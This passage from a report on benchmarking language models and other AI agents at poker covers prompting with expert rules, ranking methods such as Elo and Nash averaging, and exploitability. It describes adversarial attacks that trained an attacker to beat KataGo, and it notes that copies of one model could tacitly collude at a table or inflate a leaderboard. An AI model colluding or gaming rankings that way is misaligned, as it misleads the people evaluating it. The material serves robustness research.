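The percentages are imprecise. The improvement is a little over two standard errors for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and only about one for Claude Opus 4.7. Pooling the three models gives an average improvement of about 9 bb/100, which is more than three standard errors, so the rules almost certainly help. The plain-prompt score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Provost and colleagues' experiment, so that model's improvement may reflect a difference in the amount of reasoning as well as the advice.

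The last row shows that the rules without any language model lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt. Li and colleagues describe the rules as too weak to be a strong strategy by themselves. But they also call Slumbot a strong program and count it as an achievement that their agents lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, and by that standard the rules alone are strong too.

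A fairer measure of the model's contribution is how much it improves on the rules alone. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill did 7.5 bb/100 better, a gain of 2.7 standard errors that is probably real. Claude Opus 4.6 did 5.2 better and Claude Opus 4.7 did 4.5 better, but both gains are small enough to be luck.

Even GPT-5.5's gain doesn't show that it reasoned well. The rules don't rank the actions they allow, so always taking the first one is arbitrary and probably a poor way to play. Choosing at random might have worked better because it would have made the agent less repetitive. Li and colleagues could test this by having the program choose at random from the same list, or by giving the choice to a small model. If a small model did as well as GPT-5.5, the gain would be due mainly to the hand-written rules.

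PokerSkill also changes several things at once. It reads the cards for the model, gives advice and removes bad options, and any of these might account for most of the improvement. Testing the card-reading program without the advice would show how much models lose by misunderstanding the position. Li and colleagues favour the decision-binding explanation, but they call it a hypothesis and acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of the rules from that of the model's judgment.

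The experiment supports the claim that a language model and a set of expert rules can together play well without running a solver during the game. But the experts had learned from solvers, and their tables contain much of what a solver would recommend. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model already had this skill and needed only a better prompt, as Li and colleagues suggest when they write of "unearthing" it.

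### Training a model for poker, or giving it a solver

Developers can also put the knowledge into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. Maugin and Cazenave did this in 2025 with SpinGPT, a model for fast three-player tournaments with short stacks. According to *awesome poker ai*, they trained SpinGPT first on 320,000 decisions by expert players and then, through reinforcement learning, on 270,000 hands from a solver. Its choices then matched the solver's 78% of the time.

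SpinGPT also beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion, by 13.4 bb/100 in heads-up play. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*, a table of published results, gives a 95% interval of ±12.9 over 30,000 hands, so the true margin could be anywhere from 0.5 to 26.3 bb/100. Wizwand attributes the result to the version trained only on the expert decisions, which suggests that imitation alone was enough to compete with Slumbot.

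A result like this shows that a language model can learn poker from good examples, but it is not evidence of general strategic ability because, as in Chollet's argument, the developers supplied the skill through training. SpinGPT's score and GPT-5.5's plain-prompt score measure different things, and listing them in one ranking would obscure the difference.

ToolPoker, the system in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, lets the model query a solver for actions. Li and colleagues note that the system plays limit hold'em and depends on access to the solver.

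When a language model can use a poker solver, it contributes by describing the situation correctly, deciding when to call the solver and acting on the output. These are useful skills for an agent, but the win rate mostly measures the solver's play. A tester could count how often the model sends the solver the wrong cards or ignores its recommendations, and could include situations that the solver can't handle. The win rate is even less informative in limit hold'em, because Bowling and colleagues have essentially solved the two-player game.

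### Letting the model write the player

A model can also write a program to play for it. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, tests this by having each model write a poker bot and improve it over five stages. The bots then play a six-player round-robin tournament, and the organisers average several trials to reduce the effect of luck. Claude 4 Sonnet's bots came first. The best models tended to write balanced or aggressive bots, while the weaker ones tended to write defensive bots.

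CodeClash is a broader benchmark built on the same principle, in which models write programs that compete at several games, including poker.

Such a program avoids some of the weaknesses that models show when they play directly. It won't confuse spades with diamonds unless there is a bug in the code, and it can bluff with a probability of exactly one in three by drawing a random number. A model that plays hands badly could still write a good bot, because it may know how counterfactual regret minimisation works and can leave the calculations to the computer. The tournament result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would play if it made each decision itself. It measures whether the model can design a strategy, turn it into working code and improve it after seeing the results, which is closer to what companies now pay agents to do.

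Bots are also much easier to test than the models that write them. At the prices Li and colleagues paid, a million hands with GPT-5.5 would cost about $300,000, while a simple bot can play a million for almost nothing. If the bot can report the probability of each action, the tester can apply the full AIVAT correction, even in a match between two bots. The tester can also keep the finished program fixed and search for the strategy that beats it by the most. Luck still affects the comparison between models, because the same model may write a good bot on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Playing more hands doesn't remove this luck, so the organisers need many bots from each model to rank the models reliably.

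## How much does a ranking depend on who the opponents are?

Grok 4 did much better than Gemini 3 Pro against other language models and much worse against GTO Wizard AI. A ranking can reverse like this even without luck, because the agent that wins the most from weak players may lose to strong ones. Elo ratings, the usual way to turn match results into a ranking, don't solve this problem. Researchers have proposed several replacements, and each solves part of it.

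### A fixed opponent or a pool

A tester can have every agent play the same reference opponent, as Provost and colleagues do, or have a pool of agents play one another, as Google does in Game Arena. With a fixed opponent, a new agent needs only one match, and its score can be compared with scores from months earlier. If the opponent plays close to equilibrium, agents do well by avoiding mistakes and gain almost nothing from looking for its few weaknesses.

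An agent scores by taking chips from the other agents in its pool, so its score is relative to them. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven models at Werewolf and cautions that the model in last place is last only within a selected group.

An invented example shows how much the pool can matter. The table gives each player's average winnings in bb/100 against each opponent.

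| Player | Against the equilibrium player | Against the exploiter | Against the beginner | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | – | +10 | +20 | +15 |
| Exploiter | −10 | – | +60 | +25 |
| Beginner | −20 | −60 | – | −40 |

The exploiter bluffs and calls in ways that punish the beginner's mistakes but lose chips against sound play. It has the best average of the three. If three more equilibrium players join the pool, the exploiter's average falls to 4 bb/100 and each equilibrium player's to 6, so the equilibrium players now rank above the exploiter although nobody has changed strategy. In a large pool of only equilibrium players and beginners, the exploiter would average more than the equilibrium players as long as more than a fifth of the pool were beginners.

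The scoring rule can reverse the order too. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* explains the two rules that the Annual Computer Poker Competition used. Under "total bankroll", the program that wins the most chips over all its matches comes first. Under "instant run-off", the organisers remove the program with the largest losses, recalculate the results, and repeat until one program is left. In the example, the exploiter wins on total bankroll, but under instant run-off the beginner is removed first and the equilibrium player then beats the exploiter. Tuomas Sandholm, whose programs competed under both rules, told the poker magazine Card Player that total bankroll mostly measures play against weak opponents and instant run-off mostly measures play against strong ones.

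The results of the 2010 heads-up limit event fit this description. PULPO won on total bankroll, Rockhopper won the run-off, and no entry reached the top three under both rules (University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group, 2010). Some of the difference arose because the University of Alberta group submitted a separate version of its program for each rule. In 2016, Carnegie Mellon University also announced different places for its program under the two rules, but Waugh (2016) withdrew those results in *ACPC 2016*, a notice to the entrants, because the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards.

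A language model shows a similar pattern in *CEO-Poker* (Li, 2026), an NYU Shanghai thesis. Qwen 3.5 Plus, playing from a plain prompt, easily beat a bot that checks when it can and folds to almost any bet. Against Slumbot, however, the model lost 132 bb/100 and the bot lost only 80. Each match had only 1,000 hands, so that gap could be luck. Li also concludes that an improved agent wins far more from weak bots than Slumbot does, but the stakes can't have been the same, because the agent's reported profit from the folding bot is about 1,577 chips a hand, and at Slumbot's stakes that bot can't lose more than 100 a hand.

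### How Elo ratings work

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player one number, *R*. The difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win 76% of their matches. After each match, the system adds

*K* × (result − predicted chance)

to a player's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* is a fixed number, often 16 or 32. If *K* is 16, the favourite gains about 4 points for a win and loses about 12 for a defeat. The ratings settle when each player's total number of wins matches the prediction.

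Elo ratings depend on who wins each match, not on how many chips they win. In the example above, the equilibrium player would win almost every sufficiently long match against either opponent, so it would get the highest Elo rating even in the pool where the exploiter wins more chips.

The formula assumes that advantages add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A is 400 above C and is expected to beat it 91% of the time. Real players may not fit this pattern, and the assumption fails completely when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is called intransitivity.

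### A cycle in poker

The simple bluffing game from the start of this report, in which the pot holds 100 chips and the bettor has a flush one time in four, already contains such a cycle. Suppose three agents take turns in the two roles:

- The Bluffer always bets and always calls.
- The Folder bets only with a flush and folds to every bet.
- The Caller bets only with a flush and calls every bet.

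The table shows how many chips per deal each one gains, relative to an even split of the pot.

| Agent | Against the Bluffer | Against the Folder | Against the Caller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | – | +25 | −37.5 | −6.25 |
| Folder | −25 | – | +12.5 | −6.25 |
| Caller | +37.5 | −12.5 | – | +12.5 |

The Bluffer beats the Folder by bluffing it out of pots. The Caller beats the Bluffer by calling its bluffs, but loses to the Folder because it loses bets to the Folder's flushes and wins none with its own. No single ranking can describe all three results. Playing each of them against a fixed equilibrium opponent wouldn't separate them either, because it breaks even on average with all three.

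Suppose that agent A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, and that matches are long enough for the better agent in each pair to win 99% of them. All three agents then have the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any match. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) make this point about rock-paper-scissors in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* and add that the ratings change if someone enters the same agent twice.

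With a second copy of the Folder in the pool, the Bluffer has two easy opponents and the Caller has two hard ones. If every pair plays equally often, the Bluffer's rating rises by about 90 points and the Caller's falls by about 90. Elo now gives the Bluffer a 74% chance of beating the Caller, although the Caller wins 99% of their matches. Something similar could happen on a public leaderboard if a developer enters several versions of one model that play alike.

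Even without copies, the schedule can change the ratings. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that players' long-run ratings depend on how often each pair meets when their advantages aren't additive, meaning that A's advantage over C isn't the sum of A's over B and B's over C. Vals AI uses TrueSkill, which Balduzzi and colleagues describe as closely related to Elo.

Cycles also occur between serious programs. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one between an older Go program, Zen, and two partial versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. The version with only a value network, which judges positions, won 70% of its games against the version with only a policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to the results of eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

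One response is to keep more than one number for each player. Balduzzi and colleagues added two numbers describing a player's style to its Elo rating, and the extended system picked the right favourite in all three pairings. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* describes language models by several skills, using about 38,000 matches between 57 models in 30 games. It also separates losing a game from failing to finish it, for example by making repeated illegal moves. Such descriptions predict individual matches better, but they don't produce a single ranking unless someone decides how much each skill matters.

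### Nash averaging

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, keeps a single rating but changes the opponents over which it averages. The tester starts with a table of how every agent did against every other. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from the table, possibly at random, and score whatever their agent won against the other's. This is itself a zero-sum game, and its equilibrium is a mixture of agents that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several such mixtures, the method takes the most even one. An agent's rating is its average result against the mixture:

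rating of agent *i* = *p*₁*a*ᵢ₁ + *p*₂*a*ᵢ₂ + … + *p*ₙ*a*ᵢₙ,

where *a*ᵢⱼ is what agent *i* wins from agent *j*, and *p*ⱼ is the share of agent *j* in the mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues measure results between agents by the logarithm of the odds of winning, but the calculation works for any table in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, including poker win rates.

In the example with the exploiter, the equilibrium player beats everyone, so the mixture contains only that player. The ratings are 0 for the equilibrium player, −10 for the exploiter and −20 for the beginner. Adding more beginners or more copies of the equilibrium player doesn't change these ratings.

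For the Bluffer, the Folder and the Caller, the mixture is one sixth, one half and one third. The Bluffer's rating is

1/2 × 25 − 1/3 × 37.5 = 0,

and the other two also come to zero, so the method reports a three-way tie. If a second Folder enters, the two copies share the Folder's half and the ratings stay the same.

Nash averaging does not count how much an agent wins from opponents outside the mixture, so the exploiter gets no credit for winning 60 bb/100 from the beginner. That is reasonable if the agent will face strong adversaries, but not if most of its opponents will be ordinary. The ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool. Without the equilibrium player, the exploiter would come first, and the ratings would not show that a sounder opponent could beat it.

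Luck is a more practical problem in poker, because small errors in the results can change the mixture abruptly. The Folder beats the Caller by only 12.5 chips. If luck reversed that result, the Caller would appear to beat everyone, the mixture would contain only the Caller, and the Bluffer's rating would fall from 0 to −37.5. A tester should therefore recompute the ratings many times, with results drawn from each match's range of uncertainty, and report how often the order changes.

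### Alpha-rank and its appetite for data

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. *α-Rank* (2019) proposes an evolution-inspired method that also covers other games. In its simplest form, every member of a large population uses the same agent. Now and then one member tries a different agent, and if that agent does better, the whole population switches to it. An agent's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. The parameter α controls how strongly the population favours better agents. When α is very large, even a tiny advantage lets an agent take over.

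In the exploiter example, the population eventually settles on the equilibrium player, which gets a score of 1. In the bluffing game, the population cycles. The Bluffer replaces the Folder, the Caller replaces the Bluffer, and the Folder replaces the Caller, so each scores one third. But adding a copy of a player can change the scores. With a second Folder, Folders replace a population of Callers twice as fast, so the Caller's score drops to 20% and the Bluffer's rises to 40%.

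The method also needs to know who really beats whom. In 2019 Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, calculated how many games would guarantee a correct ranking when α is very large. For every possible line-up, the number of games must exceed

8 × (*M*/Δ)² × ln(2*SK*/δ).

Here *M* is the most a player can win or lose in one game, and Δ is the smallest gap between two agents' average results against the same opponents. *S* is the number of line-ups, *K* is the number of players and δ is the acceptable chance of an error.

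For ten heads-up poker agents with stacks of 100 big blinds, gaps of at least 5 bb/100 and a 5% chance of error, the formula requires about 290 million hands for each line-up. That is roughly a thousand times the 260,000 needed for an even chance of detecting one such edge. The guarantee requires so many hands because it covers every comparison at once and allows for the worst case, in which players could win or lose a full stack in every hand.

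Rowland and colleagues also give a procedure that needs fewer games and doesn't require the tester to know the gaps in advance. It keeps a confidence interval for each result and stops playing games for a comparison once the intervals of the two results no longer overlap. It still can't settle a comparison between two agents that are exactly equal.

### The equilibrium rating

Kelly shows that Game Arena uses Elo ratings for chess and an "Equilibrium Rating" for Werewolf, but doesn't explain how Google calculates the Equilibrium Rating. It probably follows the method in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a rating of the same name.

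Liu and colleagues treat the evaluation as a game in which each player chooses a model or a test question. They find an equilibrium and rate each model by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. At an exact equilibrium no switch brings a gain, so the best possible rating is zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the ratings are the same as those from Nash averaging.

Larger games usually have several equilibria. For example, driving on the left and on the right are both stable, and a rating based on one would be wrong for the other. Liu and colleagues therefore add a rule for choosing one equilibrium, and copies of a model don't affect the choice.

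A rating system also influences what developers build. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. Successive models specialised in the skills that the test questions happened to emphasise when rated with Elo, but kept a broader range of skills when rated with equilibrium ratings. If the same thing happened in poker, a leaderboard full of players who fold too often would encourage developers to build agents that bluff often.

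### How common are cycles?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles are most common among players of middling skill. The paper pictures a game as a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top.

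Part of the argument is a proof that enormous cycles exist. Two Go programs could use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, and then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged list. Go allows at least 1,000 bits of such signalling, which is enough for a cycle of 2^1000 strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would play like this, so we learn little from the proof about the agents that testers compare.

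Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. They varied how far ahead a search program looked and which random choices it made, and included some agents that tried to lose. As predicted, intransitivity was greatest in the middle of the skill range. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform.

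If poker has this shape, rankings in the middle of a leaderboard depend most on who else is in the pool, and the order of truly strong agents is more reliable. But Czarnecki and colleagues assume games without chance, so their argument may not hold for no-limit hold'em. They also found an exception in Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their troops between several battlefields. As in poker, good players have to mix their choices to stay unpredictable. The variety of strategies needed in Blotto kept growing with skill instead of shrinking.

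Low exploitability is a separate reason to expect only small cycles among the very best heads-up poker players. If every agent in a group has an exploitability below 1 bb/100, none of them can beat another by more than that, and any cycle between them is too small to matter. The language models at the top of current rankings are far from this level. Even GPT-5.5, given a plain prompt, lost 13 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, so its exploitability is at least that high. Coming first in a pool of language models therefore doesn't mean a model has reached the level where cycles are small.

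### More than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. A player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If all three match, nobody pays. Everyone choosing at random with equal probability is an equilibrium, and each player then breaks even on average.

Now suppose that two of the players always match each other's choice. The third still plays the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random, but is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point a game. The equilibrium only ensures that no player gains by deviating alone, and here two have deviated together.

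Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, could play as if they were cooperating without having agreed to, because they respond to the same situation in the same way. In poker, they might rarely bluff each other and so leave most of the losses to the other players, and a ranking would count the resulting profit as skill.

Deliberate collusion can also be hard to detect. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyses a television game, similar to Werewolf, in which a group votes to expel hidden traitors. If the honest players vote at random, the traitors can coordinate their votes without standing out. The paper proposes that everyone vote in a fixed pattern, such as for the person on their left. A poker tester can't impose such a pattern, but can compare how two agents play at the same table with how each plays without the other.

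Seating also matters, because a player who acts after a reckless opponent sees that opponent's bet before committing chips. The dealer position moves after each hand, but the players stay in the same order, so one agent can keep this advantage for a whole session. Six players can sit around a table in 120 different orders, and there are 210 ways to choose six players from ten models. A fair ranking has to average over many of these combinations, because a model's result can change completely with the seating, as it did in Vals AI's test.

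Pluribus played well against professionals at six-player tables, though its strategy had no theoretical guarantee. No strategy is known to be safe against every combination of opponents at such tables, so a six-player benchmark has no obvious reference player, and a program's score always depends partly on who else is at the table.

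## Does a winning agent withstand an opponent that looks for its weaknesses?

An agent that wins many matches may still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Match results measure its average performance against the opponents it met, but robustness depends on the worst case, when an opponent has studied the agent and plays to exploit its habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an equilibrium player but loses every game to one who always chooses paper. Even a Go program that plays far better than any human lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

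### Two kinds of mistake

Provost and colleagues divide poker mistakes into two types. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses chips even against perfect play. A frequency mistake is choosing, too often or too rarely, an action that equilibrium play mixes with others.

Expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes can both occur in the earlier bluffing game, where the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent calls half of all bets. A bettor who checks with a flush wins 100 chips but would have won 150 on average by betting, so checking is an expected-value mistake that costs 50 chips on average. A bettor who bluffs with every bad hand makes a frequency mistake, which costs nothing until the opponent notices and starts calling every bet.

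Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to the player it faces. An agent's exploitability can be several times what it loses to such an opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained a simple agent at two small games, then compared how much it lost against a near-equilibrium player and against a best response, the strategy that wins the most from it. The near-equilibrium player won 87% as much as the best response in Liar's Dice, a bidding game with hidden dice, and 30% as much in Leduc hold'em.

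### Computing the worst case

To compute exploitability exactly, a tester needs the probability of every action the agent might take in every situation. Once these are fixed, finding the opponent's best response is a one-player problem. A program works backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decisions, it averages the result of each action over all the hands the agent could hold, weighted by how likely the agent was to have played them this way, and keeps the action with the best average.

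Kuhn poker is small enough to work out a best response by hand. Suppose the second player follows Kuhn's optimal strategy but never bluffs with the 1. The first player's best response is as follows.

| First player's card | Best play | Average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bet | +7/6 |
| 2 | Pass, then fold to a bet | 0 |
| 1 | Pass, then fold to a bet | −1 |

If the first player bets with the 3, an opponent holding the 1 folds and loses one chip. An opponent holding the 2 calls a third of the time and loses an average of 4/3 chips. Passing with the 3 would win only one chip. With the 2, the first player can safely fold to any bet, because the opponent bets only with the 3.

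Averaged over the three cards, the first player wins 1/18 of a chip, compared with a loss of 1/18 when both sides play optimally. Never bluffing as the second player therefore has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per deal. The mistake is only in how often the player bluffs, and an equilibrium opponent would gain nothing from it.

A computer can find the best response to a stored Leduc strategy in 30 microseconds, according to Timbers and colleagues. Limit hold'em is close to the largest game for which an exact best response can be computed. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) made this possible in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* by avoiding a full pass through every sequence of play. No-limit hold'em can have more than 10^160 decision points, and nobody can compute exact exploitability for it. A tester can still find a lower bound. If an opponent playing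 by the rules beats the agent by 50 bb/100 on average, the agent's exploitability is at least 50 bb/100.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe local best response, a method that takes little computation to find a lower bound on how much an agent would lose to its strongest possible opponent. The attacking program knows the agent's strategy but not its cards.

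It begins by treating every pair of cards the agent could hold as equally likely. After each of the agent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the agent would take that action with that pair, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the agent always raises with aces and raises a tenth of the time with a weak hand, a raise makes aces ten times as likely, relative to the weak hand, as they were before.

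The attacker then values each action it could take, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. Folding is worth zero. If *w* is the attacker's chance of having the better hand at the end, calling a bet is worth

*w* × pot − (1 − *w*) × price of the call.

When there is nothing to call, a bet of size *a* is worth

*f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w*′ × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*′) × *a*],

where *f* is the chance that the agent folds and *w*′ is the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The attacker chooses the action with the highest value.

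Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the attacker has a 20% chance of winning if it checks. Checking is then worth 20 chips on average. If the agent folds 70% of its hands to a bet of 100, and the attacker wins 10% of the time when called, betting is worth 70 + 0.3 × (20 − 90) = 49 chips. Because the agent folds too often, an attacker with this information gains more by bluffing.

Lisý and Bowling played this attacker against four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, over 100,000 hands for each setting. The table gives the largest loss they found for each program.

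| Program | Loss to local best response (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 479 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 402 |
| Act1 2016 | 330 |
| Always folds | 75 |

Against an opponent who knew their strategies, all four programs would have lost at least four times as much as they would have by folding every hand. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in every match among the top three was less than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The competition also did not show which of the two was more robust, since Act1 lost to Slumbot but did better than Slumbot against the opponent who knew their strategies.

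Much of these programs' weakness came from treating groups of similar hands as identical, which led them to misplay the hands within each group. Even an attacker that never bet or raised won 52 big blinds per 100 hands from Slumbot by folding at the right times.

The method can also miss large weaknesses because it looks only one action ahead. An agent that always calls loses about 5,000 bb/100 to a true best response. Local best response won 3,400 against it when allowed to bet from the start, because it went all-in too early, and 4,900 when it had to wait until the turn. Another program distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 54 bb/100 to it when restricted to those sizes, although a true best response with the same restriction would have won 9. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, local best response won 240.

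The method loses to newer programs that calculate their strategy during play. It lost more than 35 bb/100 to DeepStack and 88 bb/100 to ReBeL, the program in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). According to *DeepStack* (2017), its program may be much harder to exploit, or finding its weaknesses may take a more sophisticated search.

### Training an attacker

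A more general approach is to freeze the agent and use reinforcement learning to train another program to beat it. Timbers and colleagues combined this with a search that uses the frozen agent's strategy to predict its replies. In simplified hold'em, their attacker won 99% of the maximum possible winnings against an agent that acts at random, while local best response won 65%. *OpenHoldem* (2020) applies the same idea to full no-limit hold'em and suggests measuring the attacker's winnings with a method that corrects for luck, such as AIVAT.

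A trained attacker can fail because its training was too short. *NashDreamer* (2026) therefore checks that the attacker does at least as well against the agent as a copy of the agent would. If it doesn't, the search for weaknesses was inadequate, and the result is not evidence of robustness. *NashDreamer* also trains ten attackers from different random starting points and reports the most successful, since the weakest attackers' results are poor evidence of the worst case.

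### How amateurs can beat a superhuman Go program

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns Go, which unlike poker has no hidden information. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their attacker could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but had no access to the network's internal settings. It learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win.

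The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained the attacker again.

The second attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

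The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to become rarer near the top of the skill range, but this one includes the strongest public Go program.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from records of the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional unbeatable. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

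### Later defences

KataGo's developer then added positions with such rings to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the new version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the developer's continued training on known attacks. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness.

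| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences a human would barely notice. The 91% attacker used a new method, in which it got KataGo to give away two stones and then exploited the rule against repeating a position.

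The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, and training the attacker that won 42% took 26%. Defending against any one known attack was easy, so a tester who reuses old attacks will overestimate robustness.

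These experiments show that a program can play far above human level and still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. They are weaker evidence about poker solvers, because KataGo learned by playing against itself to win, whereas counterfactual regret minimisation is designed to approach an unexploitable strategy. Both research teams suggest counterfactual regret minimisation as a possible remedy for such weaknesses. A language model playing from a prompt doesn't have the protection this method is designed to provide.

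### What is known about language models

Nobody appears to have published an exploitability figure for a frontier language model in full no-limit hold'em. Provost and colleagues call the models "likely highly exploitable" because they mix their actions so little, but leave measuring this to future work. The direct evidence comes from much smaller games.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on matching pennies. Two players each pick one of two actions. Row wants the choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on one action. At equilibrium, Row should still play each action half the time. But with the prize at eight times its base value, all six models chose that action at least 95% of the time when they reasoned before choosing. A Column player who knew this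 would earn at least 30% more than at equilibrium.

In many of their written answers, the models worked out the correct mixture of actions but then argued for a single one. Kingston and colleagues also found that some small models repeated one action whatever cards they held.

Foster then offered the models a random-number tool. To measure how exploitable they still were, he split each model's answers in half, found the strategy that best exploited one half, and scored it against the other. Without the split, the strategy would profit from chance patterns in the sample, and even a perfect player would look exploitable. Against four of the models, some of which often did not use the tool, these strategies earned about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used it in most decisions, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

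Repeated play gives an opponent more to learn from. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a program that predicts patterns won 0.215 points a round from GPT-4.1 over 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The habits GPT-4.1 showed against one opponent didn't give another opponent a simple rule for beating it, so a tester needs attackers that adapt. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tested a language model against ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots. The model lost when simply told to play at random, but roughly broke even when prompted to write a random string first and derive its move from that.

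Applying local best response to a language model in hold'em would be expensive. For each bet size it considers, the attacker needs the model's response with each of up to 1,326 pairs of cards. Considering two bet sizes would multiply the cost of a hand by about 2,650. GPT-5.5 costs roughly $0.30 a hand, so the 1,300 hands needed to detect a loss of 100 bb/100 would cost about $1 million, even if the model always responded the same way to the same situation.

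A tester could get a useful lower bound on how much an opponent can win from the model for much less money. The tester would record 5,000 ordinary hands, estimate the model's habits from them, have a solver compute a strategy that exploits those habits, and play it against the model for 5,000 new hands. This would cost about $3,000 at GPT-5.5's price. The bound would hold even if the estimate of the model's habits were wrong, because the best possible opponent would win at least as much on average as this strategy does.

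### Softmax's poker ladder

OS Poker, a competition run by the AI company Softmax, combines exact measurement with the full game. Its four levels are Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, heads-up no-limit hold'em and six-player no-limit hold'em. Each entrant writes a prompt. At each decision, the game server sends Claude that prompt with the cards and betting. Every hand starts with equal stacks, and the server uses duplicate play.

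For Kuhn and Leduc poker, Softmax reports each entrant's exact exploitability. It also has two scripted opponents, "house" and "rock". "House" plays an exact equilibrium in Kuhn poker and follows simpler rules in the larger games. "Rock" always makes the same choice in the same situation and is exploitable by design. An entrant that breaks even with "house" but wins little from "rock" may be hard to exploit but unable to take advantage of a weak player.

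Low exploitability in Kuhn poker doesn't guarantee low exploitability in hold'em, because a prompt could contain Kuhn's complete solution in a few lines and no solution that short exists for hold'em. High exploitability in Kuhn is more informative, since an agent that can't mix its actions with three cards is unlikely to manage it with 52. However, Softmax uses exploitability only as a calibration figure and ranks entrants by a single Elo rating across all four levels, so an entrant can rank first without anyone having searched for its weaknesses.

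### Does a weakness matter if nobody finds it?

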